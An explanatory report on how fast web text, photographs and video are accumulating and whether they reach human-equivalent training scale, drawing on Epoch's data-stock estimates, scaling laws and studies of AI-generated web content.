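# Growth of image and web data and whether it will reach human-equivalent training scale

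## What the question asks and how data is counted

Language models learn from text, and image recognisers learn from photographs or video. Much of this data comes from the web. AI forecasters therefore ask how long the supply will last and whether it is growing fast enough to train a machine to human level.

"Human level" can mean two things here, and whether image and web data will reach it depends on which is meant. The *intake target* is the amount of data a person takes in by a given age. The *performance target* is the amount of data a given training method would need to produce a model that performs a task as well as a person does.

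The supply of text passed human intake long ago. In a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so even the low end of his range is about 50,000 times a person's total.

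The performance target can be much further away. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, trained image models without human labels on 1,301 hours of video resembling what people see. He extrapolated that one of his two algorithms would need about a million years of video to match people on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. Twenty years of continuous video, which is more than any twenty-year-old has seen because people sleep, would be tens of thousands of times too little.

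The two targets differ because of data efficiency, meaning how well a learner performs for a given amount of data. The intake target depends on people and hardly changes, while the performance target depends on the method and task, so a better method can lower it quickly. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) estimated that a larger model using sharper images could reach roughly human accuracy on ImageNet from 20,000 hours of video, or 2.3 years. That is about 400,000 times less than Orhan's million years. Both figures are extrapolations, and differences in the test may account for part of the gap, but the amount of video could not plausibly have grown by that factor in two years.

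People disagree about whether a person's intake should include evolution. Some count billions of years of natural selection as training, which would make a comparison with a single childhood unfair to machines. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a leading model's terabytes of parameters. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and objectives for learning. If so, the intake target still measures what a child receives, but there is no reason to expect a machine without the child's inherited way of learning to do as well on the same amount of data.

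### Tokens, stocks and datasets

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the rule of thumb that one token equals 0.8 of an English word, so a 100,000-word book is about 125,000 tokens. The rule suits English prose better than other material. The tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-4 averages 4.4 characters per token on web pages and about half that on mathematics problems.

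A *stock* is all the data of one kind that exists at a given time, whether or not anyone trains on it. Much of it is low quality, and developers can usefully train on the good part more than once. The *effective stock* adjusts the total for both quality and repetition. For public text written by people, Villalobos and colleagues estimated it at around 300 trillion tokens in 2024.

A *training dataset* is the distinct data that one model trains on. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) define its size as the number of unique datapoints, so repeated data doesn't count towards it. The number of tokens a model processes can be quite different. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla processed 1.4 trillion tokens in training, which included 3.4 passes through its copy of Wikipedia but only about an eighth of its collection of computer code.

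### Why images are harder to count

Images have no natural unit like the word. A photograph can have any resolution, and many image models cut it into square patches and treat each patch as a token. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 tokens. The same image at 952 by 952 pixels, the resolution in the 2023 estimate above, becomes 4,624 tokens. The larger version shows finer detail, but it does not contain eighteen times as much to learn from.

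In the 2024 revision of their Epoch paper, Villalobos and colleagues count each image as about 30 tokens, the geometric average of a low and a high figure. The low figure, about three tokens, is an earlier estimate of the least information an image carries. The high figure is the hundreds of tokens that image encoders often use, with much redundancy. The true value could be ten times larger or smaller.

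The number of images in a video depends on the frame rate. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a camera that records thirty frames a second does not gather thirty times the information of one that records one frame a second. Orhan kept five frames a second, which turned his 1,301 hours of video into about 23 million images. One frame a second would have yielded 4.7 million, and thirty about 140 million. Villalobos and colleagues count each second of video as one image, or 30 tokens, and suspect that even this is too high, because most of a video's useful content may be in the speech.

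The exchange rate between images and tokens doesn't matter much when a comparison stays within one medium. Hours of video on the web can be fairly compared with hours of video in a childhood at any exchange rate, provided the hours are similar in kind. The rate matters when someone adds images to text, or compares what a person sees with the text a model is trained on. The range from 3 to 300 tokens per image then creates a hundredfold uncertainty, before counting uncertainty in any other estimate.

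### Doublings and years

Amounts of data span so many factors of ten that it is easier to count in doublings. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. The *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Two formulas connect a target with a date:

Doublings required = log₂(target / current amount)

Years required = doublings required × doubling time

A negative number of doublings means that the supply has already passed the target, as it has for the words a person takes in.

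The doubling time follows from the growth rate. In the 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues modelled the stock of images on the web as growing by 8.14% a year. The doubling time is then ln 2 / ln 1.0814, or about 8.9 years. For the datasets used to train language models, the 2024 revision found growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. That is a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, every year, and a doubling every 9.5 months. The difference becomes very large over a long gap:

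| Growth needed | Doublings | Years at 8.14% a year | Years at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 29 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 88 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 177 | 15.8 |

The growth assumed in the last column cannot continue indefinitely, because a dataset cannot be larger than the stock of data developers draw it from. Once the largest dataset matches the stock, it can grow only at the stock's slower rate. The forecast also depends on which figure is used as the "current amount". Starting from the largest training dataset gives the time until someone trains on enough data, while starting from the stock gives the time until enough data exists. Forecasts that mix the two can be wrong by decades.

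The formulas also assume a fixed target, which is reasonable for the intake target but doubtful for the performance target. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the data required every two years while the stock doubles every 8.9 years. The ratio of required data to stock would then halve every 1.6 years, with about four-fifths of the progress coming from better methods.

### Scaling laws

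To estimate a performance target, researchers need to know how fast a model improves with data. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted this one:

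L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the results.

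The exponent β determines how much a given amount of extra data reduces the data penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported a β of 0.28, but their fitting procedure had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula and got a β of about 0.37. With the corrected exponent, halving the data penalty takes a little under seven times as much data, or 2.7 doublings, rather than roughly twelve times as much.

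Even so, returns are small at the scale of large models. Putting Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens into the corrected formula gives a floor (E) of 1.82, a size penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.075. Doubling the data would cut the data penalty to 0.058 and the total loss by less than 1%. The formula does not show how much that would improve the model at any actual task. E is also not a human score, so the formula gives no performance target until someone measures people on the same scale.

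*Compute-optimal training* divides a fixed amount of computation between model size and data to give the lowest loss. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so with computation fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion as computation increases, so a hundredfold increase in computation requires about ten times the data. They put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, and a model with 1 trillion parameters would need some 21 trillion tokens.

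"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter by training Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%. This is only one comparison at large scale, but a later refit of the paper's formula also supports the ratio. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the paper's other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues refit the formula and got about 20.

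Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule for allocating training compute, not a measure of how much data a model needs to be good. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often prefer *overtraining*, which means giving a smaller model more data than the rule prescribes, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter.

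Patel uses the formula to argue that developers could not get far by using enormous models to make up for scarce data. The two penalties add, so unlimited parameters can at most remove the size penalty. In a compute-optimal model, the size penalty equals β/α times the data penalty. An infinitely large model could therefore reach the same loss with its data cut by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is about 8.5 with the original constants and 7 with the corrected ones. Patel rounds this to 10, but he puts the gap between people and models at thousands to millions of times.

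The argument is sound if the formula holds for models far larger than any used to fit it, but that is a big assumption. The argument also covers only text and one family of models. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off in other media but did not test it, and the 2023 estimate for vision relied on scaling up the model, the data and the image resolution together. So the limit of about three doublings is well supported for current language models but much less so for images.

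Studies of vision often use a simpler relation, in which accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of data:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(D)

Multiplying D by ten adds 1 to its logarithm and so adds b percentage points to the accuracy, whether D was a hundred hours or a million. In Orhan's experiment, the algorithm behind the million-year estimate reached 42.6% accuracy on the full 1,301 hours of video. His extrapolation to 90%, the level he took as human, implies a gain of about 7 points for every tenfold increase in video. Going from 43% to 50% would therefore take ten times the data, going from 50% to 57% would take ten times as much again, and reaching 90% would take nearly seven tenfold increases in total.

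A target calculated this way is very sensitive to the slope. Orhan's other algorithm did about equally well on the full dataset, at 43.7%, but its line was flatter, at roughly 4.6 points per factor of ten, so its estimate was more than a billion years. Both lines are based on experiments with 1.3 to 1,301 hours of video, a range of three factors of ten, and the estimates extrapolate at least six factors of ten beyond that.

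## How much text is on the web and how fast it grows

The doubling formulas need a current amount and a growth rate, and nobody can look up either one for text. The web has no register of its pages, many pages require a login, and some disappear every day. Researchers therefore estimate the stock of text by multiplying quantities they can measure or guess, such as the number of internet users and the length of a typical page. Their estimates differ by more than a factor of a thousand, mostly because they count different things.

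### Five counts from 2022

Villalobos and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock in five ways. The broadest model covers recorded speech. It assumes that each person says or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and that 0.5% to 50% of those words pass through a digital device in a phone call, text message or video meeting. The percentage range is little more than a guess, and the total includes words that nobody kept.

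A second model multiplies the world's population by the share of people online and by 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year, then adds up the years. Another starts from the amount of content uploaded to popular platforms. YouTube users upload about 500 hours of video a minute. If 5% to 50% of it contains speech at 9,000 words an hour, that is 0.13 to 1.3 trillion words a year. The researchers added tweets and blog posts and assumed that these three sources make up 5% to 40% of the internet.

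The remaining two models count web pages. One takes the tens of billions of pages that search engines cover and assumes each has 500 to 50,000 words. The other uses Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives public web pages roughly once a month and is a main source of training text. It assumes that half the text in each crawl is new.

| Model | Median, trillion words | 90% interval | Growth per year |
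|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 | 5.2% |
| Internet users | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 | 8.1% |
| Popular platforms | 441 | 121 to 1,460 | 8.1% |
| Indexed websites | 221 | 52 to 6,530 | not estimated |
| Common Crawl | 96 | 45 to 284 | 16.7% |
| All five combined | 741 | 69 to 71,300 | 7.2% |

The combined interval, about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ words, is too wide to predict when training text will run out, and only its low end is relevant to anyone training a model today. Villalobos and colleagues had the least confidence in the models behind the upper end, and suggested interpreting the range by who could obtain the text. About 10¹⁴ words is probably within reach of a single rich company such as Google, and 10¹⁵ within reach of all the large technology companies together. Humanity might collect 10¹⁶ if it spent years recording every message, call and meeting.

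Villalobos and colleagues estimated high-quality text separately. They started with digital books at 100,000 words each, some 170 million scientific papers at 6,000 words each, and public computer code. Material of this kind made up 30% to 50% of the best datasets of the time, so they scaled up the total and got about 9 trillion words, with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. They assumed that all high-quality text grows by 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy, although their reason applies only to text written by professionals such as scientists and authors. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than curated books and papers, so they raised their estimate of good text about fivefold.

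### Counting pages in 2024

The 2024 revision relies on a simpler product. It multiplies the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page, and divides by the number of bytes in a token:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published figure is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It can differ from the product of the inputs' medians without either number being wrong, because each input is a range of possible values and medians do not generally multiply. For example, if two quantities can each be 1, 2 or 10 with equal probability, their medians multiply to 4, but the median of the nine possible products is 10. The page count is skewed in the same direction, since its interval runs from the median divided by 2.5 to nearly five times the median. This skew probably explains some of the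 difference, which is small compared with the published interval.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index using a method from an earlier study of search engines. They measured how often words occur in a large sample of cleaned web pages, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion and a mean of 330 billion, with 95% of the distribution between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

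The method depends on Google's result counts, which are not very reliable. Google's API, which the researchers used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words. The sample could also be unrepresentative. About 45% of pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one estimate for the whole web is 20%, and the lower share would make the index up to 2.25 times larger. Changes in vocabulary matter much less, since using word frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021 changed the result by under 10%.

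Common Crawl had about 75 billion distinct addresses, which at the same 7,000 bytes a page comes to 130 trillion tokens. This is the most reliable of the 2024 figures, because anyone can download the archive and check it. The estimate for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, is 3,100 trillion tokens, six times the indexed web.

### Text behind a login

A separate calculation for closed platforms gives a lower number. The researchers estimated the amount of text on each platform and divided it by the platform's share of web traffic. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who write an average of one post and five comments a month, which adds up to roughly 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Since Facebook gets 3.6% of web traffic, this implies a total of around 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram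 and 140 trillion from Reddit, which was included as a check because its posts are public. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion.

Adding the indexed web brings this to 1,270 trillion, about two-fifths of the figure for the whole web. The discrepancy isn't surprising, because people visit Instagram mainly for pictures, so its share of traffic is a poor measure of its share of text, and Villalobos and colleagues claim accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

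Private messages may be a larger store. Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to 165 trillion tokens a year at 4.5 tokens a message. They seem to have multiplied the average message length in their source, 5.66 words, by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing by it. Dividing gives about 7 tokens a message and a total nearer 260 trillion. On either figure, two or three years of messages would match the indexed web. But Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will train on them at scale, because of the legal obstacles and because competing companies hold the data. Closed text therefore adds little to what a developer can use, although there is a lot of it.

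### Whether the web is still growing

The size of Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for roughly a decade, with no clear growth, even though the number of internet users rises by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. Villalobos and colleagues offer three explanations.

One possible explanation is link rot, in which web addresses stop working as sites close or reorganise. Most estimates put it at 2% to 16% of links a year. Some of the content reappears at a new address, but the rest is gone. If the web loses pages about as fast as people add them, its size stays level. Alternatively, Google may hold its index at a fixed size to limit costs, dropping the least useful pages as better ones appear. Or Google and Common Crawl may both be missing growth outside the West, where most new internet users live.

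If Google caps its index, the flat line doesn't show whether the web is growing. Villalobos and colleagues settled on growth of 0% to 10% a year, which seems reasonable given how weak the evidence is. At 10%, the stock of text doubles every 7.3 years and grows 2.6-fold in a decade. Even that is far slower than the growth of training datasets.

Their theoretical model falls inside this range. It assumes that the average user writes the same amount every year, so that the text produced in a year is proportional to the number of people online. The stock in year y is then proportional to the sum of all person-years of internet use up to that point:

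S(y) ∝ ∫ H(x) × σ(0.15 × (x − 2016)) dx, from 1950 to y

H(x) is the world's population in year x. The function σ is an S-shaped curve for the share of people online, which starts near zero, passes 50% in 2016 and levels off near 100%. Once nearly everyone is online, the amount of text produced each year rises little while the total keeps increasing, so the growth rate falls. With population held constant for simplicity, the formula gives growth of about 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2040.

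The researchers checked the curve's shape by fitting it to the number of Reddit posts per month. An exponential alone could not reproduce the slowdown in Reddit's growth, and an S-curve alone flattened out completely. The product of the two matched recent years better. This is modest support, because it comes from one site and the combined curve has more freedom to fit the data. It also tests only how fast people post, not whether their posts survive.

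The formula doesn't account for deleted text, so it describes an archive better than the live web. If 2% of the text on the live web disappeared each year, growth would fall from 8% to 6%. If 16% disappeared, the live web would shrink by 8% a year. Link rot doesn't reduce the stock for a developer who saved copies before the pages vanished.

Common Crawl, an archive of this kind, holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). These figures count captures, and the same page can be captured many times, so the total is consistent with an estimate of 75 billion distinct addresses. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, counted an average of 2.74 billion captures per crawl across the 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. About 58% had at least 500 characters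 of main text. At 7,000 bytes a page, an average crawl would hold nearly 5 trillion tokens.

Common Crawl made about nine crawls a year over that period. If half the pages in each crawl were new to the archive, as in the 2022 model, it gained about 13 billion addresses a year, or 17% of 75 billion. That is faster than the web itself could plausibly grow. A page that is new to the crawler may be ten years old, so the archive can keep growing at this rate only until it catches up with the web.

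### How much new text people write

All of these estimates predate good measurements of how much web text language models now produce. The measurements depend on detectors, which are programs that look for statistical differences between human and machine writing. A detector makes two kinds of error. It misses some AI text, and it flags some human text. If p is the true share of pages with AI text, s is the share of such pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of human pages it wrongly flags, then

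share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and the true share is

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Several studies estimate that between a third and a half of newly published web pages are AI-generated or AI-assisted. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, using the oldest saved copy of each to date it as closely as possible. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram v3, a commercial detector. The share of new sites it classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from roughly zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to about 35% by the first half of 2025.

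The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles and found a higher AI-generated share. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl and checked them with three detectors. Primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new ones within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and the share has stayed around half since early 2025. An earlier version of the study, which used a different detector, Surfer, also found roughly equal numbers of AI-generated and human-written articles. Changing detectors therefore made little difference, but articles are only one kind of web page, and one that is easy to produce by machine.

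The AI-written share of all existing pages is lower, because many are old. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in a July 2026 crawl. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Dolezal and colleagues reported the same figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because Pew's covers everything dated from late 2022 to mid-2026, while Dolezal and colleagues measured pages when they first appeared. According to Pew's notes on method, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random selection.

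Visokay and colleagues found AI text on a much higher share of existing pages. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, corrected for detector errors and weighted the sample to match the whole crawl. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. For English-only pages, their estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's.

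Both teams used the same detector, an open version of Pangram, on pages from the same archive. Detector error explains only a little of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues found that it catches roughly 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's 10% to just under 13%. The corrected figure would reach 32.8% only if the detector had caught just 28% of the AI pages in Pew's sample. The teams set different cutoffs for what counts as AI text, and Visokay and colleagues left out short pages and removed menus and other standard page elements, which could matter a good deal. Until someone runs both procedures on the same pages, a range of 10% to 33% for English is safer than either estimate.

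False alarms are also a problem. Visokay and colleagues set their detectors to flag 1% of human text in test collections, but on real pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages mixing English with another language. They treated all flags from that period as errors and used them to correct later years. Pangram's newer commercial model supported that assumption, flagging only two of the 20,100 old pages they ran it on. The correction is less reliable for other languages, where the open model caught 36% of AI text in tests, most of which used writing from 2023 models. The estimate of 17% for pages with no English is therefore much less certain than its interval of 15.4% to 18.4% implies.

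The same team also estimates that growth in the share has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. Graphite's plateau is consistent with this, because AI text's share of all pages can keep rising while its share of new articles stays flat. The types of site also differ. About four-fifths of the increase came from the least-linked sites, mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and a sample of articles may include few of their pages.

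On these estimates, the supply of human text could shrink even as the web grows. If AI text went from 11% to 24% of pages between January 2025 and August 2026, as the estimates of Visokay and colleagues imply, the share of pages without it fell by about 9% a year. The total number of pages would have needed to grow by about 10% a year to keep the number of human-written pages constant, and 10% is the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues considered plausible. Pew's figures imply a smaller decline. On .com sites, the flagged share rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 9.4% a year later, so the web would need to grow by about 4% to offset it.

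This calculation undercounts human writing, since a page counts as AI text even if a person wrote it and a model only edited it. It also counts pages rather than tokens, and it covers the live web, which loses old human pages that an archive would keep. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most-linked sites and about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. A developer who mainly uses institutional sources has therefore lost much less of the yearly supply of human text than one who uses the whole web. These figures don't show whether AI text is bad for training, which has to be tested by experiment.

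### Access, and the case of Chinese

Site owners can also restrict access to text that is still online. They can ask crawlers to stay away, forbid AI training in their terms of use, or put pages behind a login or paywall, and publishers have done more of this as AI companies' demand for text has grown. This reduces the usable text but not the total. If the web grew by 5% a year and owners closed off 5% of the open text each year, the amount of open text would stay about the same.

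Restrictions can also distort the measurements. Pew Research Center notes that Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites with paywalls and logins because it archives only publicly accessible pages. If professional publishers block crawlers more often than small businesses do, AI-written text will make up a larger share of the crawled web than of the whole web.

Chinese text shows how far the usable supply can fall below what people write. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the tracking service W3Techs that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. Yet nearly a fifth of the world's internet users are Chinese, according to HotAir's commentary *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), which also puts the Chinese share of websites at 4.3% in 2013. The amount of Chinese content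 did not necessarily fall with its share, because the rest of the web was also growing.

The 1.3% probably overstates the shortage for developers, because it counts a huge website the same as a tiny one, while training depends on the amount of data. *How China's tech companies cope with poor data quality* (Table.Media, 2024) puts Chinese at 5.2% of the data in Common Crawl, against 43.2% for English. If the 5.2% holds for tokens, Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens include about 7 trillion in Chinese before duplicates and junk are removed, less than half the number Meta used to train Llama 3.

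Much of the missing text is in apps. Stan reports that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and Douyin, its version of TikTok, do not share data with outside developers. The model of internet users would include all that writing in the stock, even though most Chinese AI companies cannot train on it. Public archives have shrunk as well. The HotAir commentary says that China's Supreme People's Court posted 23 million rulings online in 2020 and only 3 million in 2023. If those figures are right, the yearly supply of this careful, professional text fell by 87% in three years, though the courts may have written just as much.

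In June 2026, the Chinese government's National Data Administration published a draft plan to produce more high-quality training data, according to South China Morning Post's *With a global AI data shortage looming, China boosts its own supply*. Stan says the plan covers fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and autonomous driving, and has a 2028 target date. These datasets could help with specialised tasks, but they would not replace the everyday writing inside the apps. Meanwhile, some Chinese publishers have started to add bans on AI training.

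## How many images and videos exist and how fast they accumulate

Developers who run short of text can also train on images and video. Each year people take about two trillion photographs and upload roughly 30,000 years of video to YouTube alone. The usable supply is much smaller than the total because most of the photographs are private, much of the video is repetitive, and a few companies own the largest collections.

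### Estimates of images from 2022

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of images in two ways. One, a platform model, starts with the 3.2 billion pictures people shared on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook each day in 2015. They guessed that this had risen to between 5 and 20 billion a day. People often share the same picture several times, so they divided by 5 to 15 and estimated 170 billion to 1 trillion new images a year.

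They then added YouTube, counting each second of video as one image and assuming that 10% to 50% of the footage shows something usable rather than, say, a still background. On these assumptions, YouTube contributes 120 to 620 billion images a year, so about two-fifths of the "images" in this model are video frames. Adding up the years gives a stock of 9.48 trillion images.

The other estimate uses a figure of 50 to 200 billion images for 2022, which the researchers trace to Rise Above Research, a photography market research firm. Extrapolating over past years gives a stock of 1.28 trillion images. The two estimates combined have a median of 4.36 trillion.

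The interval printed around that median runs from 8.11 × 10¹² to 2.3 × 10¹³, which must be a mistake because the median, 4.36 × 10¹², is below it. The lower end was probably meant to be 8.11 × 10¹¹. When uncertainty is roughly symmetric in factors rather than amounts, the median is close to the geometric mean of the two ends, which with this correction is 4.32 × 10¹², almost exactly the published median. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) gave no interval for the stock in their summary on Epoch's website, *Will we run out of ML data?*, so it can't confirm the correction. They said that they had spent less time on images than on text, and that their image figures are best treated as lower bounds.

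The Rise Above figure also looks too low. According to Imaging Insider's *Rise Above Research Estimates that 1.13 Trillion Photos Will Still be Taken*, the firm forecast 1.35 trillion new photographs for 2021 and over 8 trillion in storage. The yearly forecast is roughly ten times the figure Villalobos and colleagues used, and the stock is more than six times theirs. Replacing their 1.28 trillion with 8 trillion would roughly double the combined median and bring the two estimates close together. That closeness would be partly coincidental, because one estimate includes video frames and the other counts photographs that people keep on their devices or online.

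Both models tie the number of new images each year to the number of internet users, as the researchers' text model does, so growth is estimated rather than measured. The resulting growth rate of about 8% a year means the stock equals about 12 years of current output. Growth slows as the number of users levels off, and Villalobos and colleagues projected only 1% a year by 2100. Constant output for 78 more years would lead to about the same rate, because the stock would then equal about 90 years of output.

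### Photographs taken and kept

Newer counts of photographs suggest slightly faster growth of about 10% a year, or a doubling roughly every seven years. The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates 1.6 trillion photos will be taken in 2023* put the number of photos in storage that year at close to 10 trillion. Its *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken* put the number at over 12 trillion by 2025.

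PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) reports a somewhat larger stock of 14.3 trillion, citing the statistics site Photutorial, which estimates that people took 1.9 trillion photographs in 2024 and 2.1 trillion in 2025. If people took 4 trillion photographs in two years while the number in storage rose by only 2 trillion, they deleted or lost about half as many as they took. This is a rough inference from rounded figures, but it shows why adding up photographs taken overstates the number available.

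Rise Above Research expects the number of photographs taken each year to grow linearly from 2025 and pass 2.5 trillion by 2029. Photutorial expects growth of 6% to 8% a year and around 3 trillion by 2030, according to 16Best's *How Many Photos Are There?*. The difference hardly matters for the total stock. If the stock gained a steady 1 trillion photographs a year, its growth would slow from about 8% in 2025 to 6% in 2030.

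The only available estimate puts the number of AI-generated images at over 30 billion since 2022, equal to about 0.2% of all photographs. It comes from 16Best, a weak source that credits Everypixel Journal, and may be well out of date. AI-generated images would make up a much larger share of public images if people had published most of them, but the estimate doesn't include how many they published.

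### The size of YouTube

At an upload rate of 500 hours a minute, YouTube gains 30,000 years of footage a year. Villalobos and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the true rate might already be as high as 800 hours a minute, or 48,000 years of footage a year.

YouTube does not publish a list of its videos, so outside researchers have to sample them. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, developed a method of drawing random videos that also estimates how many exist. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, compares it to dialling random numbers in an area code with 10 million numbers. If one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 people there have phones. His team checked about 32,000 possible video addresses per try and found a video about once in 50,000 tries, so about one address in 1.6 billion leads to a video. Multiplying the exact share by the number of possible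 addresses gave an estimate of 13.3 billion videos in December 2023.

This method counts only videos that anyone can watch. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) gives a range of 10 to 14 billion public videos on YouTube and notes that private videos would add to the total. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) have since built public tools that keep drawing random samples from YouTube and TikTok, so others can track both sites.

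The number of YouTube videos has risen quickly. Mind Matters' *Researchers reveal some closely guarded YouTube secrets* gives the sampling team's estimates as just over 9 billion in 2022 and 14.8 billion in mid-2024. The research firm Omdia put the total at 29 billion at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). By these figures, the number nearly doubled in 18 months, although Omdia may have counted differently.

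Hours of footage have grown more slowly than the number of videos, because most new videos are short. According to IBC, Omdia found that Shorts, which last up to three minutes, make up over 90% of new uploads. It estimates that YouTube holds 280,000 years of footage, an average of about five minutes per video. TechSpot reports that the typical video lasts only 64 seconds, so a minority of long videos must account for most of the footage.

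If users added 30,000 years of video in 2025, the total footage grew by about 12% that year and would double in six years at that rate. If they uploaded 800 hours a minute, it grew by about 21% and would double in under four years. Both upload rates fit the increase in the number of videos. They imply that the roughly 14 billion videos added over 18 months average 100 to 160 seconds, which is plausible when nine in ten are Shorts.

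The intake target is twenty years of continuous video, and 280,000 years is already 14,000 times that. The performance target is very demanding for one of Orhan's algorithms, for which he extrapolated a million years, but total hours would need to double only about twice to reach it. However, most YouTube footage looks quite different from the video he used.

### Converting pictures into tokens

To compare pictures with text, Villalobos and colleagues converted both into tokens in their 2024 revision. They published single figures with no intervals: 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The image figure comes from

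1 trillion images a year × 10 years × 30 tokens per image = 300 trillion tokens

The appendix gives the number of photographs as "a couple trillion" a year, which would double the result. According to a footnote, this is consistent with about 100 pictures per person, but that comes to only 0.8 trillion. The newer estimates of 12 to 14 trillion photographs in existence would give 360 to 430 trillion tokens. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the figure of 30 tokens per photograph.

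The video calculation has a larger discrepancy. At 500 hours a minute, users upload 0.95 trillion seconds of video a year. The researchers assumed ten years of uploads at this rate and 30 tokens a second. YouTube gets 7% of web traffic, so they divided by 0.07 to estimate all video on the web:

0.95 trillion seconds × 10 years × 30 tokens ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4,060 trillion tokens

This is three times the published figure. A rate of 10 tokens a second gives 1,350 trillion, so the researchers probably used that rate, although they describe 30. Even 10 is high if most of the useful content is speech, which they say carries at most 4 or 5 tokens a second.

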